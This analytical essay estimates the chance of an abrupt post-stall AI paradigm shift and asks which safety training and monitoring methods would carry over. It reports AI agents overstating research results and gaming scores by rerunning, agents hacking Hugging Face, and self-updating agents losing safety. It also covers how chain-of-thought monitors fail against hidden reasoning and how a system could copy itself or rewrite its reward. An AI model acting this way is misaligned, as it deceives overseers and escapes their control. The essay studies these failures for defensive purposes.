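The research group AI Impacts looked for jumps more systematically. Its researchers measured each jump by how many years the earlier trend would have taken to make the same progress, and called it moderate if that was 10 to 100 years and large if it was more. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* covers 38 trends in 21 case studies. Twenty of the trends had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 15 had at least one large jump. The researchers counted 88 jumps, 39 of them large, and traced them to 63 events. Only ten of those events produced a large jump that also broke clearly with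 the past trend. Katja Grace, who wrote up the results, said on AI Impacts' blog that she would be surprised if further checking added or removed more than three such events.

These counts overstate how common jumps are, because the group went looking for them. Discover magazine reported that early on, the group offered $50 to $500 for strong examples. One of the first on its list was nuclear weapons, a jump equal to about 6,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. Measuring jumps this way also works poorly if progress has stalled. If AI were improving at a twentieth of its current pace, an advance equal to five years of today's progress would count as a century of progress.

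A sudden invention doesn't always have sudden effects. AI Impacts looked for jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the previous rate. It found none from penicillin in American deaths from syphilis, but at least seven in the speed of passenger travel across the Atlantic. The study makes it hard to dismiss an abrupt arrival as unprecedented, but it can't be used to estimate the probability of one.

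Byrnes also argued that the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, could have an elegant proof, though in 2025 it was still unproved despite a million-dollar prize. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof he had found with Anthropic's Claude. It ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

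*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) records that an Anthropic team and Claude had rewritten the proof in about 76,000 lines within five days. A first solution can therefore be over 200 times longer than necessary, which fits Byrnes's view that difficulty and complexity differ. But 76,000 lines is still too long to count as a short insight, and Rubinstein's unfinished explanation for human readers already fills 265 pages. For a planner, the proof's length matters less than the fact that an LLM helped find it.

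### If AI systems find the new paradigm

Byrnes expects people to discover the next paradigm using LLMs as tools, and says the danger afterwards would be much the same if LLMs found it themselves. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested for Epoch AI whether LLMs could make a more modest discovery themselves. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of GPU time and asked for a new way to improve a trained model. They compared the results with SDPO, a recent human invention that neither LLM had seen, which lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes.

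Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain once Owen and Bye allowed for its slower training, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real gain. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups overstated the results. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, did best but still fell short of the original. Agents evidently struggle to carry out a research idea even when they are given one.

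AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* presents two other case studies that support the same conclusion. In both, agents worked for six days on the central questions of unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

SDPO is a refinement of LLM training, and inventing a paradigm is surely harder. But Owen and Bye call recent progress in the abilities involved exceptionally fast, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these abilities are getting harder to measure. The Riemann proof shows how far LLMs can go when a computer can check each step, but a new learning method can't be checked that way. Researchers have to train a model to find out whether the idea works, and the repeated runs in Epoch's test show how easily luck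 can be mistaken for success.

A long stall would be evidence that LLMs can't invent a new paradigm on their own. If they could, companies would probably have used them to find one within five years, ending the stall. If the stall lasts longer, the crucial idea more likely comes from people, or from people and LLMs together. LLMs could then speed up the work that follows, since engineering is what they do best. They might complete 30 person-years of programming in weeks, although training runs that depend on one another's results would still take time.

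### Whether a longer wait makes the jump sharper

*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* quotes OpenAI's 2023 statement *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which favours early AGI partly because a shorter wait leaves a smaller compute overhang. If chip performance per dollar keeps improving at its recent rate of 49% a year, a fixed budget will buy about 54 times as much computing after ten years.

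That matters little on Byrnes's assumptions but a lot on Greenblatt's. The wasteful first system that costs $200 million to train at 2025 prices would cost less than $4 million ten years later, so many more groups could build it. A company that needed 380,000 chips to take its AI from skilled to superhuman might already own them. Its LLM customers would be using those chips, but the company could stop serving those customers if it expected superintelligence. A long wait therefore makes a jump possible even if Byrnes is wrong about the gaming card.

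Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) concludes the opposite, that takeoff is probably slower if AGI comes later. One reason is that AI can improve its own software faster than chip designs, and chip designs faster than chip production. AI will probably automate the faster kinds of improvement first, so a late takeoff is more likely to depend on slow ones such as building factories. The other reason is that if each advance in AI is difficult, AGI arrives later and improves more slowly afterwards.

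Both reasons are good for AI that develops gradually, but they are weaker after a stall. If LLMs level off because they lack one important idea, their slow progress is evidence of how hard LLMs are to improve, but it is almost no evidence about the method that replaces them. A gradual rise still seems more likely across all late futures, and the typical one may well match Forethought's scenario for 2035, which allows for a brief AI winter followed by a slower rise. In the smaller group of futures where a new paradigm ends a long stall, extra years of progress in chips and neuroscience probably make the rise sharper.

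### The chance of a stall and a jump together

The probability of the whole scenario is the chance of a long stall (the best guess was about 10%) multiplied by the chance that such a stall ends abruptly. An abrupt end requires two things. The estimates below are judgements based on the arguments above.

| If there is a long stall | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new paradigm ends it, not more chips or money for LLMs | 40% | 60% | 80% |
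| That paradigm goes from seeming irrelevant to outperforming people within two years | 10% | 35% | 80% |
| Both | 4% | 21% | 64% |

The first row reflects how easily crashes and shortages can end without a new method, although a stall of five years or more makes a limit of the current method more likely. In the second row, the high figure is for someone who mostly accepts Byrnes's argument. The middle figure starts from Greenblatt's 10% chance of a jump, which covers all futures, including those in which LLMs keep improving. He thought LLMs would be the main route in about 65% of the futures where AGI arrives before 2035. If all his jumps happened in the other 35%, the chance of a jump in those futures would be 10/35, or 29%. The table uses 35% instead because a long stall adds to the overhang and a high LLM plateau delays the first sign. That could still be too high, since Greenblatt's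 jump of two years' progress is smaller than the one Byrnes describes.

With a 10% chance of a stall, the middle estimate for the whole scenario is about 2%. The next table shows how that estimate changes with other inputs.

| Chance of a long stall | Abrupt end 4% | Abrupt end 21% | Abrupt end 64% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.2% | 1% | 3% |
| 10% | 0.4% | 2% | 6% |
| 25% | 1% | 5% | 16% |
| 40% | 2% | 8% | 26% |

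A 30% chance of a long stall and a 20% chance that it ends abruptly give a 6% chance of a late but abrupt arrival. Across the table, the chance of an abrupt end varies 16-fold and the chance of a stall only eightfold, so better evidence about how new learning methods improve would narrow the estimate more than better forecasts of chips or investment. Small experiments could provide that evidence, for example by measuring how much compute a promising method wastes at first and how quickly researchers reduce the waste.

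The 2% also excludes new paradigms that overtake LLMs while LLMs are still improving. Greenblatt's 10% includes them, so by these estimates a jump to an unfamiliar kind of AI is several times more likely than a jump that follows a long stall. Preparation that works for any new paradigm is therefore more valuable than the 2% implies, but preparation that is useful only after years of waiting should be judged at roughly 2%.

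## Which methods of training safe behaviour would carry over

Developers of a new AI paradigm could reuse the methods, written rules and rated answers used to train LLMs, along with the experience of the people who did the work. They could not simply copy an LLM's good conduct, because it lies in the LLM's parameters and a different kind of system would have different ones. How much of what they reused would help depends on what each method requires of the system it trains.

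### A test for any method

A planner can list everything a method needs from the system, including conditions so familiar that nobody mentions them, and then check whether a new paradigm would meet each one or developers could meet it another way. A method that only needs people to watch and compare behaviour would work under almost any paradigm, but one that needs the system to understand English before safety training begins would fail on a system that learned to act without language.

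The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the LLM then learns to give answers that the second model scores highly. RLHF needs behaviour that people can judge and a system that learns from reward. With LLMs it also relies on a good starting point. A penalty keeps the trained model close to the original, so RLHF acts as "a gentle thumb on the scale" (Byrnes, 2025, *Foom & Doom 2*), mostly selecting the more helpful of the habits the LLM already has.

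Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, replaces many human judgements with written principles. The model uses the principles to criticise and rewrite its own answers, and a model also replaces the human rater in choosing between answers. The system must therefore know what honesty and harm are before this training starts and recognise them in its own work, and LLMs learn this from human text.

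In fine-tuning on examples, developers write the answers they want and train the model to predict them. An LLM writes by predicting the next word, so training it on good examples directly changes what it does. A system that acts to earn reward would learn from the same examples only that people sometimes answer this way.

For work that people can't easily judge, weaker but trusted AI systems can check and score what a stronger one does. This method depends little on how the stronger system works internally, but it needs a trustworthy judge, a modest gap in ability and work that the judge can check in pieces. Byrnes doubts that anyone could check a constantly learning system in pieces. If an AI has spent six months building a company, each decision depends on what it learned along the way, and checking one decision in a thousand could take nearly as much work as redoing the project. The judge's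 own aims might also change as it learned enough to follow the stronger system.

### How learning from ratings crossed over before

RLHF is older than chatbots, and its early successes came in systems that didn't use language. In 2017 Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used it to train simulated robots and agents that played Atari games. People watched pairs of very short clips and chose the better one. The researchers trained a simulated robot to do a backflip with about 900 of these choices, which took less than an hour to make. In 2022 OpenAI used the same method to make GPT-3 follow instructions, and it became a standard part of building chatbots.

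LLM training kept the loop in which people compare outputs, a model learns to predict their preferences, and those predictions serve as the reward. Researchers had to rebuild most of the rest. The 2017 agents started with random movements and learned all their skill from reward, whereas an LLM already has most of its skill when this training begins. Developers therefore added a round of fine-tuning on example answers and a penalty for drifting away from the original model. Raters went from glancing at clips to reading whole answers and checking facts.

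The method has since returned to robotics. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of AI models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements, describes preference training inspired by RLHF in text models.

RLHF evidently doesn't need a model trained on human text, but the 2017 experiments also showed how it can fail without one. When the team gathered comparisons only at the start of training, some agents playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies. That mistake is easy to see on a screen, but raters would find it much harder to notice a similar one in an AI that runs a company, especially if it had learned what raters like to see.

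### Hidden dependencies

Diffusion language models are a milder test than a new paradigm would be, because they learn from human text as ordinary LLMs do. But they begin with a row of blanks and can fill them in any order, while an ordinary LLM writes from left to right. In *A2D*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) applied several kinds of safety training to three of these models. The table shows how often the models then gave harmful answers, averaged over five tests, most of which use prompts meant to trick the model.

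| Model | Before | Ordinary refusal training | Adapted preference training | Method rebuilt for writing in any order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 60.2% | 51.5% | 21.6% | 6.8% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 58.4% | 49.6% | 48.6% | 9.1% |
| Dream | 40.2% | 36.4% | 22.7% | 2.8% |

The rebuilt method teaches the model to put an end-of-text marker in any blank where harmful words would go. Refusal training achieved 10% to 18% of the rebuilt method's improvement, and adapted preference training achieved 20% to 72%. Refusal training did better on plain harmful requests, where it cut LLaDA's rate from 14.6% to 5.0%.

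*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) suggests that safety training can change little more than the first few words of an answer, because a left-to-right model that begins with a refusal tends to continue refusing. A safe opening gives much less protection in a model that can write the middle of an answer first. Refusal training therefore depends on left-to-right writing, which few people would have thought to list as a requirement.

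Most safety training also assumes that learning stops before release. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of AI that keeps learning, notes that RLHF traditionally happens once, on a fixed set of preferences. According to *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), further training can weaken the safe behaviour even when the new data is harmless.

Agents that learn as they work have the same problem. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025), a coding agent stored lessons from its own past work. After three rounds it refused 54.4% of harmful requests, down from 99.4%, although its parameters had not changed. Models that trained on tasks they had set themselves kept getting less safe as training went on.

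*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that could rewrite their own instructions, memory or tools with copies that could not. The self-updating agents behaved unsafely in 316 of 720 tests and the copies in none, but the researchers had searched for tests with that pattern. A fairer comparison is across all the candidate tests, where the rates were 32% for the self-updating agents and 24% for the copies. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) finds that current alignment methods based on reinforcement learning offer only limited protection against agents becoming less safe as they update themselves. Byrnes's brain-like AGI would learn for as long as it ran, so its safety training would have to last just as long.

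### Human text as a foundation

Current methods depend most on a model that has already learned from human text. Forethought suggests that this may make the current paradigm unusually safe. Its reasoning, which is close to Leike's, is that an LLM that already knows a lot about human values is easier to train to act on them than an AI that learned from scratch to win strategy games such as StarCraft. Forethought considers this the most convincing reason to think AGI could be more dangerous if it arrives later, but still expects the overall risk of an AI takeover to be lower in that case.

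Byrnes's version of the claim is about whether an AI acts on human values, not whether it knows them. A person who watches a stranger queue for ice cream learns how to get some, but has no reason to join the queue unless they want ice cream. Byrnes thinks a reward-driven AI would likewise learn about people by watching them, but nothing it saw would make it want to behave as they do. An LLM doesn't need to want to copy people, because its predictions of what they would write become its own behaviour.

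This is also why he thinks RLHF has worked on LLMs. Raters reward friendly behaviour, but they cannot tell whether the AI would stay friendly if it could gain by betraying them. LLMs learn from human text, in which friendliness usually does last in such cases, so most of the friendliness that RLHF selects is sincere. An agent trained only by reward would have no sincere friendliness for RLHF to select.

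Byrnes attributes 99% of an LLM's competent behaviour to imitation and illustrates this with partly invented numbers for a difficult mathematical proof. An untrained model might have a 1 in 10⁵⁰ chance of producing a correct proof. That chance might rise to 0.1% after the model learns to predict text, 1% after RLHF, and 30% after reinforcement learning on answers that a machine can check. Learning to predict text would then account for 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten gained, or 95%. Nobody outside the AI companies knows imitation's real share, and it may be falling as developers use more reinforcement learning. Byrnes accepts this possibility and says it should make people more worried about LLMs.

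Byrnes (2026) argues in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* that if LLMs keep relying on imitation, they will level off and another paradigm will overtake them. If developers instead push LLMs far beyond human knowledge, he argues, they will have to use methods that select for whatever achieves a goal, and the influence of human text will fade. He expects ruthless superintelligence in both cases unless somebody invents a new technique.

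His evidence comes partly from reward-driven agents built before LLMs, which often exploited loopholes. One paused Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing. Such cases make it likely that reward-driven systems will lack human habits by default, but they don't show how hard it would be to deliberately train those habits into them.

### Designing the reward

If reward builds all of a system's behaviour, developers have to decide what to reward, and Byrnes believes nobody yet knows what to choose. He expects the obvious candidate, the model that predicts human ratings in RLHF, to fail. Building ability from nothing takes strong optimisation, which will lead the system to find cases where the predictor is wrong. An LLM trained this way may just print the word "bean" over and over, and a capable planner would competently pursue something nobody intended. The ratings also can't separate good behaviour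 from bad behaviour that nobody catches, since the rater sees the same thing either way.

Byrnes is looking to neuroscience for a better reward function. People are born with drives such as hunger, and he thinks the genome also specifies compassion and the wish to follow norms, using the equivalent of dozens to hundreds of lines of code. He wants to work out what those lines do and write something similar for AI. The reward would depend partly on what the system is thinking, whereas ordinary rewards depend only on its actions and their results.

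Even a well-designed reward could still allow unsafe actions, because a planner of this kind chooses actions by its own learned estimate of future reward, which may be wrong. As long as the system keeps learning, the real reward can correct that estimate after each mistake. This is an advantage over an LLM whose safety training ended before release. But the correction comes too late if the system has already copied itself to other computers or rewritten its own reward.

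### Ways to keep the human foundation

A new paradigm might still rely partly on imitation. In the comments on Byrnes's 2026 essay, a reader suggests that AI could imitate how people learn and invent, as well as what they know. The reader argues that people who could remember only the last hour might still invent things by taking careful notes, and would keep their social instincts. Byrnes replies that LLMs can imitate someone before and after a month of study, but can't imitate the learning in between well enough to master an unfamiliar subject. But the reader also expects that developers who tried to get this kind of open-ended invention from LLMs would probably create ruthless systems by accident.

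Developers could also build the new system on top of an LLM. Greenblatt expects this, and in a comment on *Foom & Doom 2* he says that RLHF and some ways of inspecting and controlling AI would transfer straightforwardly.

Researchers already use LLMs to control robots, which provides some evidence about whether safe behaviour carries over. Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, gave seven leading models the same five harmful tasks, such as putting a screwdriver into a toaster, as text requests and as instructions for a robot. The models refused 73% of the text requests but only 18% to 25% of the tasks when they controlled a simulated robot. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every text request but never refused in its trials on a real robot. Models often misidentified objects in the camera images, but telling them what the objects were did not raise the refusal rate,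 so misidentification can't be the whole explanation. Each task had only one wording, so the percentages are rough.

Safe behaviour doesn't pass automatically from an LLM to a system built on it, though retraining can restore much of it. In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained robot-control models on harmless tasks and then gave them dangerous tasks that required similar movements. On a real arm, a model called π0 completed 39.6% of the dangerous tasks. When its training also included an equal number of refusals, it completed 0.4%, with no loss on harmless tasks. In simulation, the remaining failures were mostly on dangerous tasks that closely resembled harmless ones, which suggests the model had partly learned surface patterns.

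Even if the new system contained no LLM, an LLM could judge its behaviour. *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) used a vision-language model, which handles images as well as text, to score how safely a robot behaved. It then used the scores to train a component that steers the robot back when it gets close to danger. Across five benchmarks, this reduced a measure of accumulated safety violations by 57% on average.

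Chen and colleagues used a similar judge to stop dangerous actions before robots completed them. On average it caught 77% of the dangerous cases across seven kinds of hazard, but none in which someone's belongings would be damaged or lost. A long stall would give developers years to find and fix such blind spots. A much more capable learner might still find others, and if its reward came from the judge, it would learn to exploit them.

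### Estimated transfer fractions

The transfer fraction is the share of the value of work on current systems that would remain if powerful AI came from a different paradigm. For training methods, it depends mainly on whether the new system has a foundation in human text. If p is the chance that it does,

transfer fraction = p × share kept with the foundation + (1 − p) × share kept without it

The table uses 50% for p because Greenblatt's and Byrnes's expectations both seem plausible. All the percentages are judgements. With the foundation, no method keeps more than 60%, because refusal training lost so much of its effect in diffusion models and robots. Without the foundation, RLHF keeps 20% because the 2017 agents learned from ratings alone. Using weaker systems as judges also keeps 20%, because existing LLMs could still do this for as long as they understood the new system's work.

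| Method | What it depends on | Kept with a foundation in human text | Kept without it | Transfer fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings (RLHF) | Behaviour people can judge; learning from reward; for gentle use, good habits to select | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| Written principles | Prior grasp of language and values; ability to judge its own work | 60% | 10% | 35% |
| Fine-tuning on examples | Examples that turn directly into behaviour; safety that survives later learning | 50% | 10% | 30% |
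| Weaker systems or people judging stronger ones | A trustworthy judge; a modest gap in ability; work the judge can check in pieces | 40% | 20% | 30% |

If p were 80%, the transfer fractions would range from 36% to 52%. If p were 20%, they would range from 18% to 28%, and judging by weaker systems would move from last place to second, behind RLHF.

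## Which methods of checking a model would carry over

After training a system, developers need to find out what it learned. They can study its internal activity (interpretability), read the reasoning it writes before it answers, or give it tests. A safety case then combines the evidence in a structured argument that the system is safe enough to use. Researchers have tried several of these methods on designs other than the standard transformer, and the results give some idea of which methods would still work after a bigger change in design.

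### Tools that crossed to recurrent networks

Each layer of a language model represents the text it has processed as long lists of numbers called activations. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers represent and what happens when they change them. Almost all of their tools were first developed for transformers, which can access every earlier word when generating the next one. By early 2024, Mamba and RWKV, two recurrent networks that compress all earlier text into a state of fixed size, performed about as well as transformers of the same size. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tried three of these tools on both networks in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*

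Steering takes the average activations for answers that show some behaviour, subtracts the average for answers that don't, and adds the difference to the model's activations as it runs. At about 3 billion parameters, this changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in a matched transformer. The logit lens treats the activations at an early layer as if they were the final layer's and shows which word they would produce. A refined version, the tuned lens, worked in both recurrent networks, and its predictions improved from layer to layer as they do in transformers.

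For the third test, the researchers fine-tuned Mamba to answer wrongly whenever the name Bob appeared in a question and correctly when Alice appeared. They trained probes, simple classifiers that take only the model's activations as input, on easy Alice questions and then tested them on hard Bob questions. The best kind of probe scored 0.78 in Mamba and 0.75 in the transformer, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probes could therefore often recover the right answer from the activations even when the model gave the wrong one. Paulo and colleagues conclude that the tools worked largely "out-of-the-box", with only light changes to existing code, but they did not try to trace a computation step by step.

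Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, compared the two kinds of network more closely using sparse autoencoders, small extra networks that rewrite activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Many features correspond to something people can name, such as a part of speech. For each feature of Pythia, a small transformer, they searched Mamba for the feature that was most active on the same text. The average correlation was 0.74, compared with 0.76 between two Pythias trained from different random starting points. Individual neurons had almost no counterparts, so a tool built around particular neurons would not have carried over. The circuit that continues a repeated sequence was similar in both, except that Mamba stored information about each word one position later.

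The closest matches were mostly simple features, such as a punctuation mark or a single word. More complex features usually correlated at 0.3 to 0.8. They also matched less well between the two Pythia models, so the change of design only partly explains the weaker matches. But the features a safety researcher most wants to find, such as a plan to mislead someone, are surely complex.

### Diffusion, loops and reasoning without words

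Newer designs have needed more work. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on Dream and LLaDA, two of the diffusion models on which ordinary refusal training had worked poorly. A diffusion model works on half-finished text, so they had to decide whether to train the autoencoder on the blanks or on the words already filled in. They also had to steer at each of 30 rounds of revision, whereas an LLM needs one intervention as it writes from left to right. After these changes, steering often worked better than in LLMs. On a score that rewards both the intended concept and fluent text, Dream scored 0.38 in its deepest tested layer and Qwen, a comparable LLM, scored −0.02, although Qwen did better in one of the middle layers.

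Looped models run the same layers several times before producing each word. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) studied Ouro, which runs 48 layers four times, and Huginn, which ran a core of four layers 16 times in their tests. Their lens measures how a small change at one layer affects a later layer, averages this over 1,000 prompts, and uses the average to translate activations into words. When they set up the lens as they would for an ordinary transformer, it showed only punctuation in Ouro's first three loops. With a separate lens for each loop, they found meaningful content from the second loop onwards.

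The researchers traced the problem using a riddle about the currency of the country shaped like a boot. The concept "Italy" was present in Ouro's second and third loops, but they could not follow it from one to the other with any lens. Ouro converts its results into something close to words at the end of each loop and encodes them again at the start of the next. Another error produced no warning. Standard recording software kept only the activity from the last loop, so a less careful team could have concluded that the early loops did nothing.

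Other models reason without words. Coconut and CODI are methods of training a model to feed its activations straight back in as its next input. In *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?*, Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues gave a small CODI model problems such as finding the final size of a team of 3 that recruits 5 people, after which each member recruits 2 more. The logit lens showed the first intermediate result, 8, in the third of the model's wordless steps and the second, 16, in the fifth.

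To check that the model used these numbers, Cywinski's team applied activation patching, which copies an activation from one run into another. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) explains that if the copy restores a correct answer in a run that would otherwise fail, it carries information the model needs. The team instead tested whether a copy could change the answer, by inserting the fifth step from problems with a different intermediate result. The model then gave the answer implied by the new number much more often than after a random replacement, though still not very often.

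Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, found the expected steps in up to 65–93% of correct arithmetic answers, depending on the model. Their method for recovering reasoning without knowing the expected steps in advance worked for most correct answers but only a minority of wrong ones. That is a serious weakness in a safety tool, because people most need an explanation when a system has done something wrong.

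Two attempts went worse. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* had already tried a pair of simpler lenses on Huginn. According to Wang and Reid, the lenses' results differed systematically and gave little evidence of a readable chain of reasoning. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, struggled to get the logit lens to work on the intermediate layers of Google DeepMind's diffusion model.

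| Outcome | Tools and systems |
|---|---|
| Worked with little or no change | Steering, tuned lens and probes on Mamba or RWKV; logit lens and patching on a small CODI model |
| Worked after redesign | Sparse autoencoders on Dream and LLaDA; the Jacobian lens on Ouro and Huginn |
| Failed or worked poorly | Matching neurons between Pythia and Mamba; simple lenses on Huginn; logit lens on DiffusionGemma's intermediate layers |

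### Reading written reasoning

Many LLMs now write a chain of thought before they answer, and another model can search it for signs of trouble. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) says this can be far more effective than watching only actions and outputs. After AI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, investigators used the agents' written reasoning to reconstruct what happened, according to Tech Brew.

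The method works only if long reasoning has to pass through text and the text means what it appears to mean. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, measure the first condition by the longest chain of computation a system can do without a readable step. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, add a rule for what counts as readable. The model must have started by learning to predict text or other material that people understand, and its developers must not have added new kinds of output or changed what the words stand for. For a standard transformer, they give the approximation

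depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

where L is the number of layers, d is how many numbers represent each token, and S is the length of the text in tokens. A model with 80 layers, 8,192 numbers per token and a text of 262,144 tokens has a depth of 80 × (52 + 18 + 17), or 6,960. If it ran all its layers four times per word, the depth would be 27,840. If it took 1,000 wordless steps in a row, the depth would be about 7 million. Developers can calculate this before they train anything, which makes it useful for judging an unfamiliar design, but it only limits how much hidden reasoning a model could do and can't show how much it does.

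The depth calculated for DiffusionGemma depends heavily on what counts as readable. Using a slightly different calculation, Engels and colleagues put it at 608,016, which is 28.6 times that of Gemma 4, the LLM it came from. They then let the model pass only words to which it gave a probability of at least 3% from one round of revision to the next. Its benchmark scores did not fall, and even in the first rounds more than 85% of those words were guesses at the final text or close to it. If these guesses count as readable, the depth is only 1.1 times Gemma 4's. The two models were also about equally easy for monitors to follow.

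The finished text can still leave out a step. In one number puzzle, DiffusionGemma had to write "Gold" wherever a number ended in 3. It sometimes wrote the 3, used it to work out the later numbers, and then replaced it with "Gold". The team warns that different training could make future diffusion models much harder to read.

This method may stop working for LLMs even without a new paradigm. Fortune (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra loops some of its computation, so part of its reasoning never appears in words. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, as quoted in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*. Raschka, who writes about how LLMs work, says that making a model bigger also moves reasoning out of the text. Even so, Sheffield and colleagues note that Astra's reasoning is substantially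 harder to monitor than the reasoning of OpenAI's earlier models, and think greater depth may be one cause. Redwood Research, where most of them work, wants companies to report regularly how much hidden reasoning their designs allow.

Brain-like AGI would fail the rule for readability because it would not begin by learning to predict text. It might learn to talk, and people could ask it what it was doing, but it would not have to think in the words it used.

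### Testing a system that keeps learning

Tests need the least from a system, only that it can attempt a task and that a person or program can judge the result. The general method would therefore work under any paradigm, but particular tests might not. Paulo's team measured steering with multiple-choice questions, such as whether the AI consents to a change that would make it use more slang. These worked on Mamba because it reads English. Engels's team had to leave out six datasets when they gave DiffusionGemma and Gemma an existing set of monitoring tests. In five, at least one model reacted too little to what the testers had changed, and in the sixth, DiffusionGemma never misbehaved, so there was nothing to detect.

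A harder problem is that a test measures only what a system can do when it is tested. An LLM's parameters normally stay fixed after release, so the result holds until developers update the model or give it new tools. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes expects a single AGI design to learn any job by itself, much as a person rapidly gets better at piloting an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot within a few hours. Such a system could fail every hacking task in an accurate safety test, be released as harmless, and teach itself to hack the following week.

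A mild version of this already happens. Shao and colleagues' coding agent refused less often after it had stored lessons from its work, so tests run before then would have missed the change.

Testers could repeat their tests, but with weekly tests, an ability that appears at a random moment would go undetected for three and a half days on average. That is a long time for a system that can master a skill in an afternoon. Repeated tests would also cover only the abilities somebody thought to include.

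Developers could instead stop the system from learning once it has passed its tests. They would have to freeze its stored memories as well as its parameters, since the coding agent changed through memory alone. The test results would then stay valid, but the system would lose much of what made the new paradigm worth using, and a company with competitors would be tempted to turn learning back on.

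A better test would measure how fast the system learns. Testers could let an isolated copy practise a harmless task about as hard as the dangerous one and record how quickly it improved. If the copy went from beginner to expert in a week, the system's failure on a hacking test would be reassuring for a few days at most. Testers could also maintain a copy with several weeks more experience than the system in use, and test that copy. If Byrnes is right that the new paradigm needs little computing power, extra copies would be easy to run. But the more experienced copy would have to face problems like those the system in use would face, and testers might not know what those were.

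### What happens to a safety case

A safety case supports a broad claim, such as that a system won't cause a catastrophe in a particular use, by dividing it into smaller claims and giving evidence for each. The smaller claims might be that the system can't do serious damage, that a monitor would detect it if it tried, and that operators could shut it down in time. Engels and colleagues point out that existing proposals for safety cases based on controlling AI systems through safeguards depend heavily on effective monitoring.

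A new paradigm could undermine all three claims at once. Continual learning would make the evidence about ability out of date, and wordless reasoning would weaken the monitor. Shutdown depends more on who controls the computers, so the claim about shutdown might hold in a data centre but not on tens of thousands of gaming cards. If each claim had a 60% chance of holding for the new system, independently of the others, the chance of all three holding would be about 22%.

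The structure of a safety case would last longer than its evidence. A developer who reused the structure would see which claims no longer had support and could make approval conditional, for example by requiring a new review after a set amount of further learning. An old safety case is dangerous if people assume its conclusion still holds, but it remains useful as a list of claims to prove again.

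### Why the results so far are probably an upper bound

Every alternative design above is closely related to the LLM. Mamba and Pythia trained on the same collection of text, split into words and word fragments the same way, so some of their features may match because the text was the same. DiffusionGemma is an adapted Gemma 4. The CODI model began as an ordinary LLM and practised reasoning in words while it learned to reason without them. Cywinski's team warns that models trained purely by reward, without reasoning in words to learn from, may develop "more alien representations". *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) likewise suggests that LLMs may be easier to understand than other kinds of AI because they work through human language.

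A larger change would affect lenses most. They translate activations into words using the same weights the model uses to choose its next word, and a system that doesn't produce words has no such weights. Sparse autoencoders don't need those weights, though researchers still have to work out what each feature means by looking at when it is active. Patching requires two comparable runs, so if a system keeps learning, researchers would have to save a copy and start both runs from it.

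A new design could also have parts that are easier to interpret, though nobody can count on this. Paulo's team found that they could also steer a recurrent network through its compressed state, and a brain-like system's running estimate of future reward would be an obvious place to look for its goals.

The table applies the formula used for training methods, again with a 50% chance that the new system has a foundation in human text. The percentages are judgements.

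| Method | What it depends on | Kept with a foundation in human text | Kept without it | Transfer fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability tools | Access to internal activity; a way to name what it represents; repeatable runs | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| Reading written reasoning | Long reasoning that passes through meaningful text | 40% | 0% | 20% |
| Ability and behaviour tests | Tasks the system can attempt; a reliable judge; abilities that stay the same after the test | 70% | 40% | 55% |
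| Safety cases | Current evidence for every claim | 50% | 20% | 35% |

Checking a model's written reasoning keeps only 40% of its value even in the favourable case, because a system that learned from text might still do most of its thinking in loops or wordless steps. Tests keep more of their value than any training method, but if the system weren't built on text, many would need new tasks, and all would need to be repeated often.

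### Lasting skills

These figures cover the methods as they exist now. Part of the value of developing a method is the skill people gain, and that part depends less on the design of the system.

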